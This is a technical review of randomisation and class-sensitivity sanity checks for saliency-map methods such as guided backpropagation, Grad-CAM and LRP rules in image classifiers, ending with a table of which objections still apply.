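In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down. They also randomised single layers, and trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. A heatmap that stays the same under these changes can't show what a network has learned.

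The heatmaps from the gradient and Grad-CAM changed. Those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly did, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network.

After the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers in Inception v3, gradient times input still showed the outline of a bird. The rank correlation with the original heatmap stayed high for absolute values but dropped to zero almost immediately when the signs were kept. Multiplying by the picture makes any heatmap look like the picture, even if the gradient is random. The basic LRP rule behaves the same way in ReLU networks without biases, so one should judge it by signed values.

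Adebayo and colleagues did not run the other LRP rules. Sixt and colleagues did, and the z-plus rule gave similar heatmaps even when some convolutional layers had random weights. They also found a bug in the original code for guided backpropagation, but the method failed in their own tests too. The points that CNN Fixations found with an untrained VGG-16 raise the same doubt about whether its results depend on the trained weights.

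A method that distinguishes classes well can still fail a test of whether its heatmaps depend on the trained weights. Guided Grad-CAM was among the best at singling out the target class in the tests of absLRP, yet it fails the randomisation test. A likely reason is that Grad-CAM selects the region while guided backpropagation draws the edges inside it, and the edges dominate the similarity score.

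### Replies to the randomisation tests

Arras and colleagues point out that some of their results on CLEVR-XAI contradict earlier comparisons. On that benchmark, z-plus beat the gradient and Grad-CAM, both of which pass the randomisation test. This shows that z-plus can give useful heatmaps, but not that they depend on the explained class, because the question may already have singled out the object before propagation began. A test of class sensitivity would keep the question and explain a different answer.

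In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), most of whom had helped to introduce LRP, question the randomisation test. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, they blurred the patches that each method marked as most relevant and found that guided backpropagation and several LRP variants were clearly more faithful than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The randomisation test, by contrast, ranked the gradient methods ahead of guided backpropagation and LRP.

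One reason is that the test rewards noise. SSIM contains the factor

( 2σ_AB + c ) / ( σ_A² + σ_B² + c )

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of two heatmaps in a patch, σ_AB is their covariance, and c is a small constant. Two maps of independent random noise have an expected covariance of zero, so they score almost zero, which counts as an excellent result. Gradient heatmaps are noisy in deep networks and benefit from this.

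Randomising a network's weights also preserves some of its behaviour. Suppose two lower neurons with activations of 10 and 1 feed a neuron through random weights drawn from the same normal distribution. If the first contribution is positive, the chance that the second exceeds it is about 3%. Regions with large activations therefore tend to stay important after the weights in the layers above them are randomised. Skip connections in residual networks add to this effect. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful heatmap should have stayed similar too.

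They accept that a heatmap should respond to the weights, but recommend using the test only to detect whether it responds at all, not to rank methods that pass. They also recommend keeping the signs, and cite work in which integrated gradients passed the test when the signs were kept.

These replies do not account for the results of the comparison between classes. That test leaves the trained weights and all activations unchanged, so surviving activations and skip connections in a half-randomised network cannot explain identical heatmaps. Noise can still make a method look more class-sensitive than it is, but it can't explain why z-plus heatmaps are the same across classes.

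### Work from 2025 and 2026

In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) argue instead that z-plus, RectGrad and guided backpropagation make the heatmap resemble the picture because they all drop negative terms.

Suppose a picture with pixel values (1, 0) activates two neurons with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). If both neurons pass back a relevance of 1, the weights add up to (2, 0), which has the same pattern as the picture. If the second passes back −1 instead, the sum is (0, 2), which doesn't resemble the picture. Zheng and colleagues prove that in a wide random network with one hidden layer and evenly distributed weight directions, the result approximates the picture. Random weights at the top of a network therefore needn't disturb the heatmap.

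In a test of competing explanations on VGG-16, starting from the top 10% or the bottom 10% of the nonzero activations in a high layer gave practically the same heatmap. This counts against large activations as the explanation. Sixt and colleagues would predict this result for the z-plus rule, because any non-negative start should end in the same pattern.

Zheng and colleagues also set most of the weights in the upper layers to zero and found that the heatmaps lost much of their content. They see this as evidence against the convergence argument. But removing nearly all connections can leave neurons with no contributors in common, or with no contributors at all, and the proof excludes those cases. The newer account is more useful for guided backpropagation and RectGrad, which Sixt and colleagues' theorem does not cover.

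The randomisation test was still in use in 2025, when *Disentangling Visual Transformers* applied it to a new image classifier and reported that the heatmaps changed greatly. The paper used absolute correlations, so the result shows that the heatmaps depend on the weights but is a poor basis for comparing them with other methods. In 2026, Sarpong and Commey listed modified backpropagation rules as a common cause of failed sanity checks, with guided backpropagation as their example. This is too broad as a general warning, since DeepLIFT also modifies backpropagation and passed.

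### Which objections still apply

| Rule | What the choice of class changes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule throughout | The details, with much noise | Tests |
| Z-plus or excitation backprop throughout | Almost only the brightness | Proof and tests |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1, throughout | Almost only the brightness | Tests |
| Composite on VGG-16 | The brightness of regions, not the details in them | Tests |
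| Composite on ResNet-50 | Much less than on VGG-16 | Tests |
| Contrastive LRP | The regions, but shared parts of the object may vanish | Tests and examples |
| Equal shares in a fully connected layer | Only the brightness | Arithmetic |

For several newer rules, the only evidence is theoretical. AbsLRP has no negative shares, so the convergence argument applies to its lower layers, and its class sensitivity must come from the contrast at the output. R-LRP keeps contributions of both signs, and its columns need not converge. But Nyiri and Gibaru tested it on the network's top prediction, so their tests don't show how much its heatmaps would change for another class.
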